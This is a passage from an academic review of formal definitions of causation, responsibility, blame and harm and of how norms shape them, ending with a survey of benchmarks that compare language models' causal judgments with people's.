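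Recovering a person's ordering therefore requires other evidence, such as whom they call the cause, which alternatives they find relevant, or what they describe as normal. Their predictions are still necessary, because a disagreement about causes can come from something other than the ordering. If Eli had said only that the assistant caused the shortage, his reason might have been that he believed the professor took his pen from a different supply. Asking Eli what would have happened if the professor had not taken a pen would rule this out.

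Even then, a causal judgment reveals only a small part of the ordering. If Dana calls the professor a cause and denies that the assistant was one, Halpern and Hitchcock's theory implies that she considers the professor's witness at least as normal as what actually happened, and that she doesn't consider the assistant's witness so. It implies nothing about how normal she would find a morning when neither man takes a pen. The inference also assumes that the theory correctly describes how she gets from an ordering to a judgment, and the answers about Lauren and Jane give us reason to doubt this. If Dana dislikes Professor Smith, her answer may reflect blame rather than what she considers normal.

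## Do definitions of harm and responsibility depend on what is normal?

People who say that someone caused a bad outcome often also say that he is responsible for it or that he harmed somebody. Computer scientists have used structural causal models to define responsibility and harm as well as causation. Their first definition of responsibility used only the model's equations and the context, but from the start their definitions of harm needed a standard of what is normal or expected.

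### Counting changes

Suppose eleven people vote and Mr. B beats Mr. G. If he wins 6–5, any one of his supporters could have made him lose by switching. If he wins 11–0, switching any one vote would not have changed the result. The Halpern-Pearl definition counts every supporter as a cause in both cases, because it lets us test whether one vote matters after changing some of the others. But each supporter seems less responsible for the 11–0 win.

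Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this by how much would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular event. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause,

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change to make the outcome depend on the event. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people have to switch before a supporter's vote decides the result, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote it would be 1/501.

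These degrees of responsibility add up to 6 in the close vote and to less than 2 in the landslide, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They also differ from legal responsibility. If two people's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it, each thrower has a degree of 1/2. But under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from one thrower, not just $50, if the other is broke. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

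*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) cites a 2010 study by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado as a sign that people assign responsibility by something like this procedure. In 2012 Ro'i Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado argued that people also consider how many different changes would make the event decisive. Halpern shows how the formula could allow for this. Suppose one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, each can split them, and all eleven go to Mr. B. One change, a suitable split of the first voter's votes, would make the second voter decisive, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. But only three of the eight other ways the first could vote would make her decisive, so a measure that counted those ways would give her 3/8.

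Even with this change, the formula can't explain all of people's responsibility ratings. In one of Gerstenberg's animations, a ball knocked another out of a third ball's way. People gave the first ball a low rating although they thought the outcome depended on it, and under the formula that dependence would make its degree of responsibility 1.

### When only one person broke a rule

The formula gives a person the same degree of responsibility whether or not they broke a rule. The pen shortage depended on both Professor Smith and the assistant, so k is 0 and the degree is 1 for each, whatever the department's rules. When Billy and Suzy both arrive and either alone would have set off the motion detector, each has a degree of 1/2, even if Billy was supposed to stay away.

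Giving some variables more weight doesn't fix this, because weights matter only when something else has to change before the outcome depends on the act. Chockler and Halpern suggest weights for a case where one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They report that both people have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and propose that weights would give the first person more. But removing either load would have prevented the collapse, so under their own definition both people have a degree of 1, with or without weights. The pen case has the same structure, so giving the professor's act more weight would make no difference.

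In his later paper, Halpern adds the normality ordering, which can change the value of k by excluding abnormal witnesses. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw without any other change, so her degree of responsibility is 1. But this witness is a world where Billy, who never misses, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If we exclude it as too abnormal, we have to suppose instead that Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

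The ordering helps most with omissions. When the 100 doctors all fail to treat a patient, the original formula gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. With the ordering, only the doctor in charge of the patient's care keeps that degree, and the other 99 have 0.

In the pen case, the professor's degree of responsibility stays at 1. The assistant's is 1 if his act still counts as a cause under the ordering and 0 if it doesn't. It can't be in between, because his witness needs no other changes. This is a crude way to represent the effect of a norm, since in Güver and Kneer's experiments breaking a dress code made Mark seem more to blame but didn't move people from no blame to full blame.

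### What someone should have known

Responsibility in this sense ignores what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected her act to have. We list the situations she considered possible before acting, work out her degree of responsibility in each, and weight each by the probability she gave it:

degree of blame = sum of P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation.

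In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A norm can enter when we decide which beliefs to use in calculating blame. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure, without knowing it is dangerous. His degree of blame is 0 if we use his actual beliefs. A lawyer could argue that he should have known about the side effect, since it is well documented in the medical literature, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. If we use the beliefs he would then have had, his degree of blame is high. The equations and the context are the same in both calculations,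 so the difference comes from a standard for what doctors ought to know.

The pen case shows how a rule could matter in the same way. Beckers and Vennekens used a probability of 0.7 that the professor takes a pen and 0.8 that the assistant does. Suppose both men know these probabilities. If the professor takes a pen, there will be a shortage only if the assistant takes one too, so the professor's degree of blame is 0.8. By the same reasoning, the assistant's is 0.7. But perhaps an assistant is entitled to expect professors to follow the rule. If we use 0.1 instead of 0.7 for the professor's act, the assistant's blame falls to 0.1. This is a plausible reason to excuse the assistant. It doesn't increase the professor's blame, which depends on what he could expect of the assistant.

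Chockler and Halpern don't offer the definition as a full account of moral blame. It leaves out what else the person could have done, and it leaves out what she intended, except to the extent that her beliefs reveal it. They say Harry Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to judge whether dropping the bombs was wrong, one would also have to consider his alternatives and what would have followed from them.

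### Better off otherwise

The most widely discussed definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. On this view, an act harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This definition does not depend on what is normal, because it compares only what happened with what would have happened without the act.

The comparative view of harm has two well-known problems. The first is preemption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so on the comparative view the heart attack didn't harm him. The second problem is that the view treats failing to benefit someone as harming him. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it is odd to say that Batman harmed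 him. Such problems so discouraged the philosopher Ben Bradley that he called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with other concepts.

The first problem is the one that the backup assassin raises for the but-for test, and definitions of actual causation can already deal with it. They don't help with the golf clubs, because Batman's decision did cause Robin to go without them. The case seems to lack any reason why Robin should have had the clubs.

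### A default level of wellbeing

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add such a reason to the model. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and they choose a default utility. An act harms the person if three things hold:

1. The act, rather than some alternative act, caused the actual outcome rather than some other outcome.
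2. The other outcome would have been better for the person.
3. The actual outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.

The first clause uses the version of the Halpern-Pearl definition that lets us hold other variables at their actual values. In the Batman example, the cannonball didn't kill Batman because he was already dead from a heart attack. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives. Being alive is a reasonable default and is better than being dead, so the heart attack harmed him.

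The second clause keeps the definition from applying whenever someone is badly off. Suppose surgery can relieve a patient's disease for a while but can't cure it, and without surgery she dies. If the default is good health, she falls short of it even when the operation succeeds. But the alternative was worse, so the surgeon didn't harm her.

Under the third clause, Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Nothing in the story suggests that Robin should expect any, so the default is the utility of not having them, and his utility isn't below that. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default could be the utility of having them, in which case Batman would have harmed him by keeping them.

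Beckers and colleagues make the same point with an example about tipping. Batman considers leaving a waiter a tip but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is that the waiter gets a tip, so Batman harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, Batman didn't harm him. The two cases can have the same equations, context and utilities and differ only in the default, so a definition of harm that leaves out the default can't distinguish them.

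This argument has the same form as the argument from bogus prevention, but it concerns harm instead of causation. It also depends on the examples being as alike as they seem. One could object that the waiters' cases differ in utility rather than in what is normal, because an American waiter who gets no tip goes home with too little money, while a European waiter has his wages. But this objection doesn't apply to Robin, who can value the clubs equally in both versions of his story.

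The definition also has a stricter form, for acts that prevent something worse. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car steers into a safety fence because it is about to hit a stationary car. Its passenger, Bob, suffers a minor injury instead of a serious one. If we hold fixed that the car doesn't hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt if it hadn't steered into the fence, so steering into the fence harmed him. But it did not "strictly" harm him, because without holding that fixed, he would have been worse off if the car had done nothing. Bob may reply that the car should have alerted him and let him steer around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and he could have avoided the obstacle, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer and Bob can therefore agree about the default and still disagree about strict harm, because they disagree about which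 alternatives belong in the model.

### The size of a tip

In a second paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure how much harm an act does. For each alternative act and the outcome it could have led to, they calculate

harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility of the other outcome) − utility of the actual outcome).

The harm done by the act is the largest of these numbers, counting only alternatives that meet the causal condition. Because the calculation uses the smaller of the default and the other outcome, nobody is harmed by failing to get more than the default or more than was possible.

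Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and a 20% tip is customary. Let the waiter's utility be the tip divided by 100, so the default is 0.2. The restaurant takes only cash tips, there is no cash machine nearby, and Alice has $5 in her wallet. If she leaves $1, the most she could have left was $5, so the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, she does no harm, even though the customary tip is $20. The table also shows what happens if she has $30, and if nobody expects a tip.

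| Alice's tip | $5 in wallet, 20% customary | $30 in wallet, 20% customary | $30 in wallet, no tip expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| $1 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0 |
| $5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| $20 | not possible | 0 | 0 |

Leaving $30 would be best for the waiter, but Alice avoids harming him if she leaves $20 or more. Minimizing harm and maximizing utility can therefore lead to different choices, and how much these differ depends on the default.

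Which of two treatments is less harmful can depend on what is normal for the patient, even when the possible outcomes and their probabilities stay the same. In one medical example, a drug keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure her completely (utility 1), but it kills 10% of patients (utility 0). If the default is full health, the drug does a harm of 0.5 and surgery has an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. But if she has taken the drug for years and is used to her condition, 0.5 may be a reasonable default. The drug then does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.05, so the drug is less harmful.

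Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be a range. If guests usually spend between $15 and $20 on a child's birthday present, a cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits her, and one within the range does neither. Under the comparative view, almost any difference is a harm or a benefit.

### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the comparative view but let the modeler choose what to compare an act with. Instead of a default level of wellbeing, they specify a default action. The harm is how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action, or 0 if she would have been no better off. When we can't be sure what would have happened, we average over the possibilities:

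harm = sum of P(outcome under the default action, given what happened) × max(0, utility of that outcome − actual utility).

Richens and colleagues want algorithms that choose treatments to take account of harm as well as survival rates. Suppose half of all patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are equal, but the researchers observe that doctors prefer Treatment 1. If the default action is not to treat, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without treatment.

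The default action can also represent obligations. If Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, she does no harm, because the natural default is for her to keep them. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. Similarly, a passing stranger has no duty to treat a patient, so the default is no treatment, and leaving him untreated does a harm of 0. If a doctor's guidelines require Treatment 1, her default is to give it. Since the patient died untreated, he would have survived with Treatment 1 only if it had cured him, which has a probability of 0.6. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the harm done by a doctor who left him untreated is 0.6.

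To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues count only some of the paths by which an act affects the outcome. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have. To find the direct harm of Alice's theft, we ask how Bob would have fared if Alice hadn't stolen the clubs, while holding fixed that Eve doesn't steal them.

The modeler has to decide in each case whether to use direct harm or total harm. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2 from him. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead, which stops Eve from torturing him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues think that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. They use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because she shot him to spare him the torture. That moral distinction is sensible, but it comes from the modeler, not from the equations. Under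 the other definition, with being left alone as the default, both acts harm Bob but neither strictly harms him.

### Doctors, thieves and a drowning soldier

The two groups have criticized each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, nobody who takes the default action can do harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction. If prescribing it is the default, there is nothing else to compare it with, yet the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a baseline and doesn't have to be the right or usual thing to do. To find out whether the drug was harmful, they say, we should compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection, but it also means that the default action doesn't always represent what is normal and sometimes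 only makes the question more precise.

They also disagree about the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and take being cured as the default. By their count, Treatment 2 harms every patient it kills (20%), including those the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of patients die after it and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, doctors could avoid all harm by treating nobody. That is true, but Richens and colleagues recommend weighing harm against expected utility, not just minimizing it. In this example, giving Treatment 2 would be better than doing nothing unless each unit of harm counted as an additional loss of more than three units of utility.

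A robbery is the most awkward case for a default utility. Bob has $1. Alice uses his credit card to steal $50, and Eve, who sees this, gives him $50 out of pity, so he again has $1. If the default is that he has $1, he is not below it, so Alice did not harm him. But most people would probably say that the theft harmed him and the gift made up for it. Using direct harm, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's gift fixed, compare Bob's $1 with the $51 he would have had without the theft, and get a harm of $50. The default-based definition would need a default of at least $51 to give the same result, and nobody thinks Bob was entitled to that much.

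A defender could give the model a separate outcome for the time before Eve's gift. Bob was then $49 in debt, compared with a default of $1, so the theft did $50 of harm, which Eve later repaired. This seems right, but it requires the modeler to notice that the final outcome doesn't show Bob's earlier loss. The comparative view has the same problem, since without the theft there would have been no gift. So does the definition by Richens and colleagues if we use total harm.

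In another of their cases, Alice keeps her golf clubs, as she has every right to do. Unknown to her, Eve plans to rob Bob, and does, but wouldn't have dared if he had been holding a club. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default must be better than being robbed. But then Alice harmed him too, since he would have been better off if she had given him her clubs. The problem disappears with default actions, because Alice's default is to keep her clubs and Eve's is not to rob anyone.

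Beckers and colleagues could respond by adding the normality ordering, which their definition leaves out, to its first clause. In the witness for Alice's decision, she makes an unusual gift and Eve doesn't commit a robbery. This witness is less normal than the actual world in one respect and more normal in another, so the two are incomparable and Alice's decision isn't a cause. In the witness for the robbery, Alice keeps her clubs and Eve leaves Bob alone. This witness is more normal than the actual world if robbery counts as abnormal even for a determined thief, in which case only Eve harmed Bob.

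The ordering doesn't help with every counterexample. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had tried, and another kills him because the officer doesn't try. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter doesn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. The ordering doesn't exclude the witness, a successful rescue with no shooting, because it is normal. The problem comes from holding the first sharpshooter's inaction fixed, so the causal clause needs a different repair.

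### Can one standard supply the others?

These definitions use normality for different purposes. The ordering restricts which alternatives can show that an act was a cause. The default utility sets the level of well-being below which we speak of harm. The default action, when it represents a norm, sets what we expect of a particular agent. We can see the differences by applying the definitions to the pen example. Suppose the receptionist's utility is 1 if she has a pen when she needs one and 0 if she doesn't.

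| Measure | Standard used | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | None | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility with an ordering | Which witnesses are normal enough | 1 | 1 or 0 |
| Harm, by Beckers and colleagues' definition | Default utility: she has a pen | 1 | 1 |
| Harm, by Richens and colleagues' definition | Default actions: he leaves the pens, the assistant takes one | 1 | 0 |

A default utility is defined for the person harmed, so it can't distinguish between two people who affected her in the same way. For example, the receptionist should have had a pen, and each man's act left her without one. The rule governs what each man may do, and the model has to represent that separately. We therefore can't recover an ordering or a set of default actions from a default utility.

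Deriving a default utility from a default action is easier than the reverse, but not always possible. Beckers and colleagues note that in a fixed context, one could set the default utility to whatever the default action would produce. This works for the tip, where leaving 20% gives the waiter a utility of 0.2. It fails when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has an allergic reaction, because the default would then be the patient's actual, miserable condition. It also gives different defaults for different agents. In the case of Alice's golf clubs, Alice's default action leaves Bob robbed, while Eve's leaves him with everything he had. This makes it possible to excuse Alice, but Bob no longer has a single level of wellbeing he can expect.

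An ordering contains more information. We could take the default actions to be what each agent does in the most normal worlds, and the default utility to be how well off the person is in those worlds. If several worlds are equally normal, we get a range, as with the birthday presents. In the most normal worlds of the pen case, the professor leaves the pens alone and the assistant takes one, which gives the last row of the table.

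But what is normal for a person may not be what she is owed. Suppose everyone in a town has a cough because a factory pollutes the air. If the ordering reflects what usually happens, coughing is normal, and the factory harms nobody by keeping things as they are. If it reflects what ought to happen, the default is healthy lungs. Anyone who combines both into one ranking has to decide how much each counts, and the right balance may differ between judging causes and judging harm. The same question arises for the patient who is used to her drug. Full health and her usual condition are both reasonable defaults, and we could not use a ranking of worlds to choose between them unless we had already decided which to use.

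### Do norms change ordinary judgments of harm?

Neither group tested its definition of harm on ordinary people. Both rely on examples where they expect readers to share their judgments, though the two groups' own judgments sometimes differ. The closest evidence Beckers and colleagues offer is a study by Francesco Rigoli and others. Its participants made different choices about the same monetary outcomes, with the same probabilities, depending on whether the setting was described as low or high value. A shift in the default utility could explain this, but Rigoli and his coauthors attribute it to a change in the utilities themselves. The participants were also choosing for themselves, not judging whether anyone had been harmed. Richens and colleagues cite research by Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich suggesting that people more readily attribute harm to someone who causes it directly than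 to someone who causes it as a side effect. This supports the distinction Richens and colleagues draw between direct and total harm, but not a role for norms.

The experiments on causes give some reason to expect norms to matter here too. If "harmed" partly means "caused to be worse off", whatever affects judgments of causation should also affect judgments of harm. The simplest test would be to repeat the pen experiment and ask whether each man harmed the receptionist, or left her worse off. If people say that only the professor harmed her, a default utility isn't enough to represent what they mean. But "harmed" may also sound like an accusation, so it would be hard to tell whether their answers reflected judgments of harm or of blame.

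A natural event would avoid that difficulty. Suppose a farmer is about to harvest 120 tonnes of apples when a frost destroys 20 of them. In one version she usually harvests 120 tonnes, and in the other she usually harvests 80. On the comparative view, the frost harmed her equally in both. If her usual harvest sets the default, the frost harmed her only in the first version, because in the second she still has more than usual.

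## Do language models make the same norm-sensitive causal judgments?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing. Much of that writing is about who or what caused something, so a model could pick up people's habit of singling out the event that broke a rule as the cause. Researchers have tested this by giving models the stories from the psychology experiments and comparing the models' answers with people's. The direct tests described here date from 2023 to 2025, and the models in them are now several generations old.

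### Six factors in 144 stories

For *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues transcribed 144 stories from 20 papers on causal judgment and collected yes-or-no answers to each from 25 people. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on without permission, and the horse breaks. People tend to say Billy caused it to break.

Two experts labeled the stories for six factors that earlier experiments had found to matter:

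- causal structure (conjunctive or disjunctive)
- agent awareness (aware or unaware)
- norm type (prescriptive or statistical)
- event normality (normal or abnormal)
- action or omission
- time (early, late or simultaneous)

A story was labeled "yes" if more than 60% of people answered "yes" to it, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. There were 48 "yes" stories, 50 "no" stories and 46 "ambiguous" ones, so a model that always answered "no" would agree with people 35% of the time. The table shows how often some of the models agreed with people, with margins of error of about six percentage points.

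| Model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 41.3% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 37.8% |
| Claude v1 | 36.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 34.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | 32.3% |

Most of these models did little better than always answering "no". The researchers warn against comparing chat models like GPT-4 with the older models, because they asked the chat models for a label but calculated the older models' labels from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

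A single score doesn't show why a model disagrees with people, so Nie and colleagues also estimated how much each factor moved the answers:

effect of a factor = average P(yes) in stories with one value − average P(yes) in stories with the other value.

People were about 25 percentage points more likely to say "yes" when the event was abnormal than when it was normal. The effect was larger for text-davinci-003, but the smaller models didn't show it. People were also more likely to say "yes" when the norm was prescriptive rather than statistical. GPT-4 and Claude v1 showed the same tendency, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT showed a strong tendency in the opposite direction.

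These averages are hard to interpret. The method comes from surveys that combine attributes at random, but each MoCa story has whatever attributes its original authors chose. Alpaca-7B, for example, didn't treat abnormal events as more causal than normal ones, yet it seemed to share people's preference for prescriptive norms. If a model's judgments don't depend on whether an event broke a norm, they are unlikely to depend on which kind of norm it was, so the stories about each kind probably differ in some other way. The average effect of abnormality also combines conjunctive stories, where people rate an abnormal event as more causal, with disjunctive ones, where they rate it as less causal, so a model could match the average and still get both wrong.

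Some of the disagreement came from misreading the stories. When Nie and colleagues asked models to explain ten of their mistakes on the causal stories, text-curie-001, a small model, got the facts wrong in eight, and GPT-4 in none. Given a few examples, text-davinci-002 identified the causal factors in a story with 85.5% accuracy, though its answers often differed from people's. A model can evidently identify that someone broke a rule without giving the rule the weight that people do.

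### The BIG-Bench items

Many later scores come from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests for language models. Nie and colleagues had submitted an earlier version of their stories to it. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the BIG-Bench causal judgment task has 190 stories from 30 papers, and that 187 of the stories are also in BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

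*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reprints one of the items, Hitchcock and Knobe's story about two wires. The question is whether the black wire, which was supposed to touch the battery, caused the short circuit. The model is asked how "a typical person" would answer, so the task tests how well it predicts people's judgments. A model could do this well without tending to make the same judgments itself.

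The 187 questions include 141 about causes and 46 about whether someone did something intentionally. GPT-4o's overall score was 62%, but Zhang and colleagues found that it answered 85% of the intention questions correctly and only 55% of the causal ones, where guessing would give 50%.

The average person scored 69.6% on the task, and the best scored 100%. The average is low because the majority's answer is counted as correct, even if the majority was only 51%, so many reasonable answers are marked wrong. A model that scores above 69.6% matches the majority more often than the average person does, but it doesn't necessarily have better causal judgment.

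### Giving the model a theory

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve these scores by combining a language model with a formal theory of actual causation. Their method, HCR-Reasoner, has three steps:

1. The language model lists the events in the story, whether each one happened and in what order, and which one the question is about.
2. For each possible cause, the model judges whether it was an actual cause under the version of the Halpern-Pearl definition that holds other variables at their actual values. It also judges whether the event was necessary, whether it was sufficient, whether it broke a norm, and whether someone did it knowingly.
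3. A fixed set of rules turns these judgments into "yes" or "no".

An event that was both necessary and sufficient gets a "yes". If the outcome needed several events, an event gets a "yes" if it broke a norm or was intentional. Otherwise, the model compares the events by their timing, and an event gets a "yes" only if it was more responsible than the others. If any one event was enough, the earliest gets a "yes". If the events happened at the same time, the model uses norms and intentions to judge which was most responsible.

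In the researchers' version of the story about Janet and Kate, oiling the machine isn't Kate's job, but she notices that Janet has forgotten to do it and doesn't do it either. Kate's omission was necessary but not sufficient for the breakdown, and it broke no norm, but it was intentional, so under the rules she caused the breakdown. That is also the official answer, although most people in the experiment by Henne and colleagues denied that Kate caused the breakdown when oiling the machine wasn't her job. Kate's noticing may explain the difference.

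This method marks each event as normal or abnormal but doesn't rank whole situations by normality. The mark is enough to reproduce abnormal inflation in the pen vignette, where the professor's act counts as abnormal because it breaks the rule. But when the outcome requires both events, the method's rules don't depend on whether the other person broke a norm, so they can't produce supersession. When either of two simultaneous events is enough, the rules presumably favor the one that broke a norm, which is the opposite of abnormal deflation.

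The researchers tested the method on the BIG-Bench questions and on a new dataset, HCR-Bench. To build HCR-Bench, they removed 54 unsuitable BIG-Bench items, including those about intention, which left 133. They added 30 more by asking about a different event in the same story. GPT-4o then rewrote 155 of these 163 items six times each, changing the setting but keeping the logic, which brought the total to 1,093.

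| Percentage correct | BIG-Bench causal questions, model alone | With HCR-Reasoner | HCR-Bench, model alone | With HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.5 | 74.6 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 70.5 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 72.6 | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 67.5 |

The method helped every model in the table, while asking models to think step by step didn't consistently improve their results. For GPT-4o, almost all of the gain on HCR-Bench came from the rules. With only the first two steps, its accuracy was 58.5%, about the same as without the method. Like text-davinci-002, it could partly identify the relevant factors but didn't combine them in a way that predicted people's answers.

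The HCR-Bench results are weaker evidence about people than the BIG-Bench results. Each rewritten story kept the original's official answer, and only four people took the test, answering 100 questions and averaging 65.75%. The researchers also checked that their rules, applied to each rewritten story's annotations, gave the official answer. A model that judged every factor as annotated and followed the rules would therefore get every rewritten story right, so these stories can't show where the rules differ from people's judgments.

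GPT-4 was the most accurate model with the method, but its accuracy seemed to depend heavily on whether it judged an event necessary and little on whether it judged the event an actual cause. Zhang and colleagues suspect it was using a shortcut instead of the intended reasoning.

### Predicting when people disagree

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reused 142 of the MoCa stories in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They asked models for the majority's answer, or "ambiguous" if people would be split about evenly, and added 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes. GPT-4o and o3-mini both scored 54% on the whole set, compared with 38% for guessing. Training models to reason at length before answering had brought very large gains in mathematics, but o3-mini, which was trained this way, did no better here than GPT-4o.

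Gemini 2.0 Flash got 45% of the MoCa questions right. It missed 44 of the 45 ambiguous ones, 24 of the 49 with the answer "no" and 10 of the 48 with the answer "yes". It was right about 65% of the time on the stories where most people agreed, and much of its low score came from failing to predict disagreement. The ambiguous category is also a little arbitrary. When Billy and Suzy both arrive on time and either could have set off the motion detector, 15 of 25 people said Billy caused it to go off, which counts as ambiguous, but one more "yes" would have changed the label.

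Kazemi and colleagues also report that Gemini's answers sometimes failed to reflect the role of norms. In their example, the central computer deletes dangerous emails because Alice and Zoe are both logged in, and only Zoe is breaking the rules. Gemini answered that Alice caused the deletion, which the researchers say people tend to deny. But the official answer in their table is "yes", the same as Gemini's. When one person breaks a rule, people may be less willing to call the other person a cause even if the majority's answer stays the same, and a test that records only the majority's answer can't detect that effect.

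### What would agreement show?

A model might give the same answers as people because the stories were in its training data. The pen vignette has been in print since 2008, many papers discuss its results, and the BIG-Bench questions are online. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that models have memorized popular datasets for a different task, working out which variables affect which. The low scores on MoCa suggest that the models of 2023 weren't just reproducing published results, but later models may have been trained on more of this material.

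The rewritten stories in HCR-Bench partly address the problem. If models had relied on memorized exact wording, their scores should have dropped sharply on the new versions. Without HCR-Reasoner, three of the five models in the table did slightly worse on HCR-Bench than on the original causal questions, and two did slightly better. But a model could still recognize a familiar plot in a new setting. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* also includes questions based on scenarios that other researchers had moved to a chemistry lab to test for memorization, but these questions are about necessary and sufficient causes, not norms.

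Even on new stories, a model could match the majority's answer without weighing norms and causal structure as people do. For example, a model that always named the rule-breaker would get the pen vignette right while ignoring causal structure. A better test would vary the norm and the structure separately and ask for ratings. If the model judged as people do, its ratings would show abnormal inflation and supersession in conjunctive stories and abnormal deflation in disjunctive ones. The urn games would be an even harder test, since they have no rule-breaker to name.

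A study of responsibility found a difference between matching people's answers and weighing factors as people do. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked ten models how much blame or credit each person deserved when a pair tried to lift a box. Each person's force was their strength multiplied by their effort. Suppose a strong person uses 40% of her maximum effort but still applies more force than a weak person using full effort. If the box doesn't move, a judge who looks only at force will blame the weak person more.

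People's answers depended on how hard each lifter tried and how much harder they could have tried. Force best explained most models' answers, although larger models agreed with people more closely about failed lifts. The study didn't involve broken norms, but considering how hard someone could have tried is similar to considering what the professor could have done instead of taking a pen.

### Studies from 2026

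More recent studies test newer models, but on other kinds of causal judgment. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on problems about how likely a cause or effect is, given what else has happened. Most models followed the rules of the causal structure more closely than people did and lacked people's typical biases.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday events, such as what happens to soup on a table when someone turns on the stove. People averaged 71%, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. But Gemma 4 12B, which scored only 61%, gave answers more like people's than either of those models did. If the same is true of judgments that involve norms, a more capable model might be less likely to single out the professor, perhaps because it would base its answer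 on the fact that the shortage depended equally on both men.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models and people agreed almost completely about whether a patient was responsible for harmful behavior, but the models were much less willing to say the patient was at fault. If part of the effect of norms on people's causal ratings comes from blame, models that are reluctant to blame may show a smaller effect. Güver and Kneer's story about the green cap could help test this. A model that ignored the cap would agree less with people who read one story and more with people who compared two.

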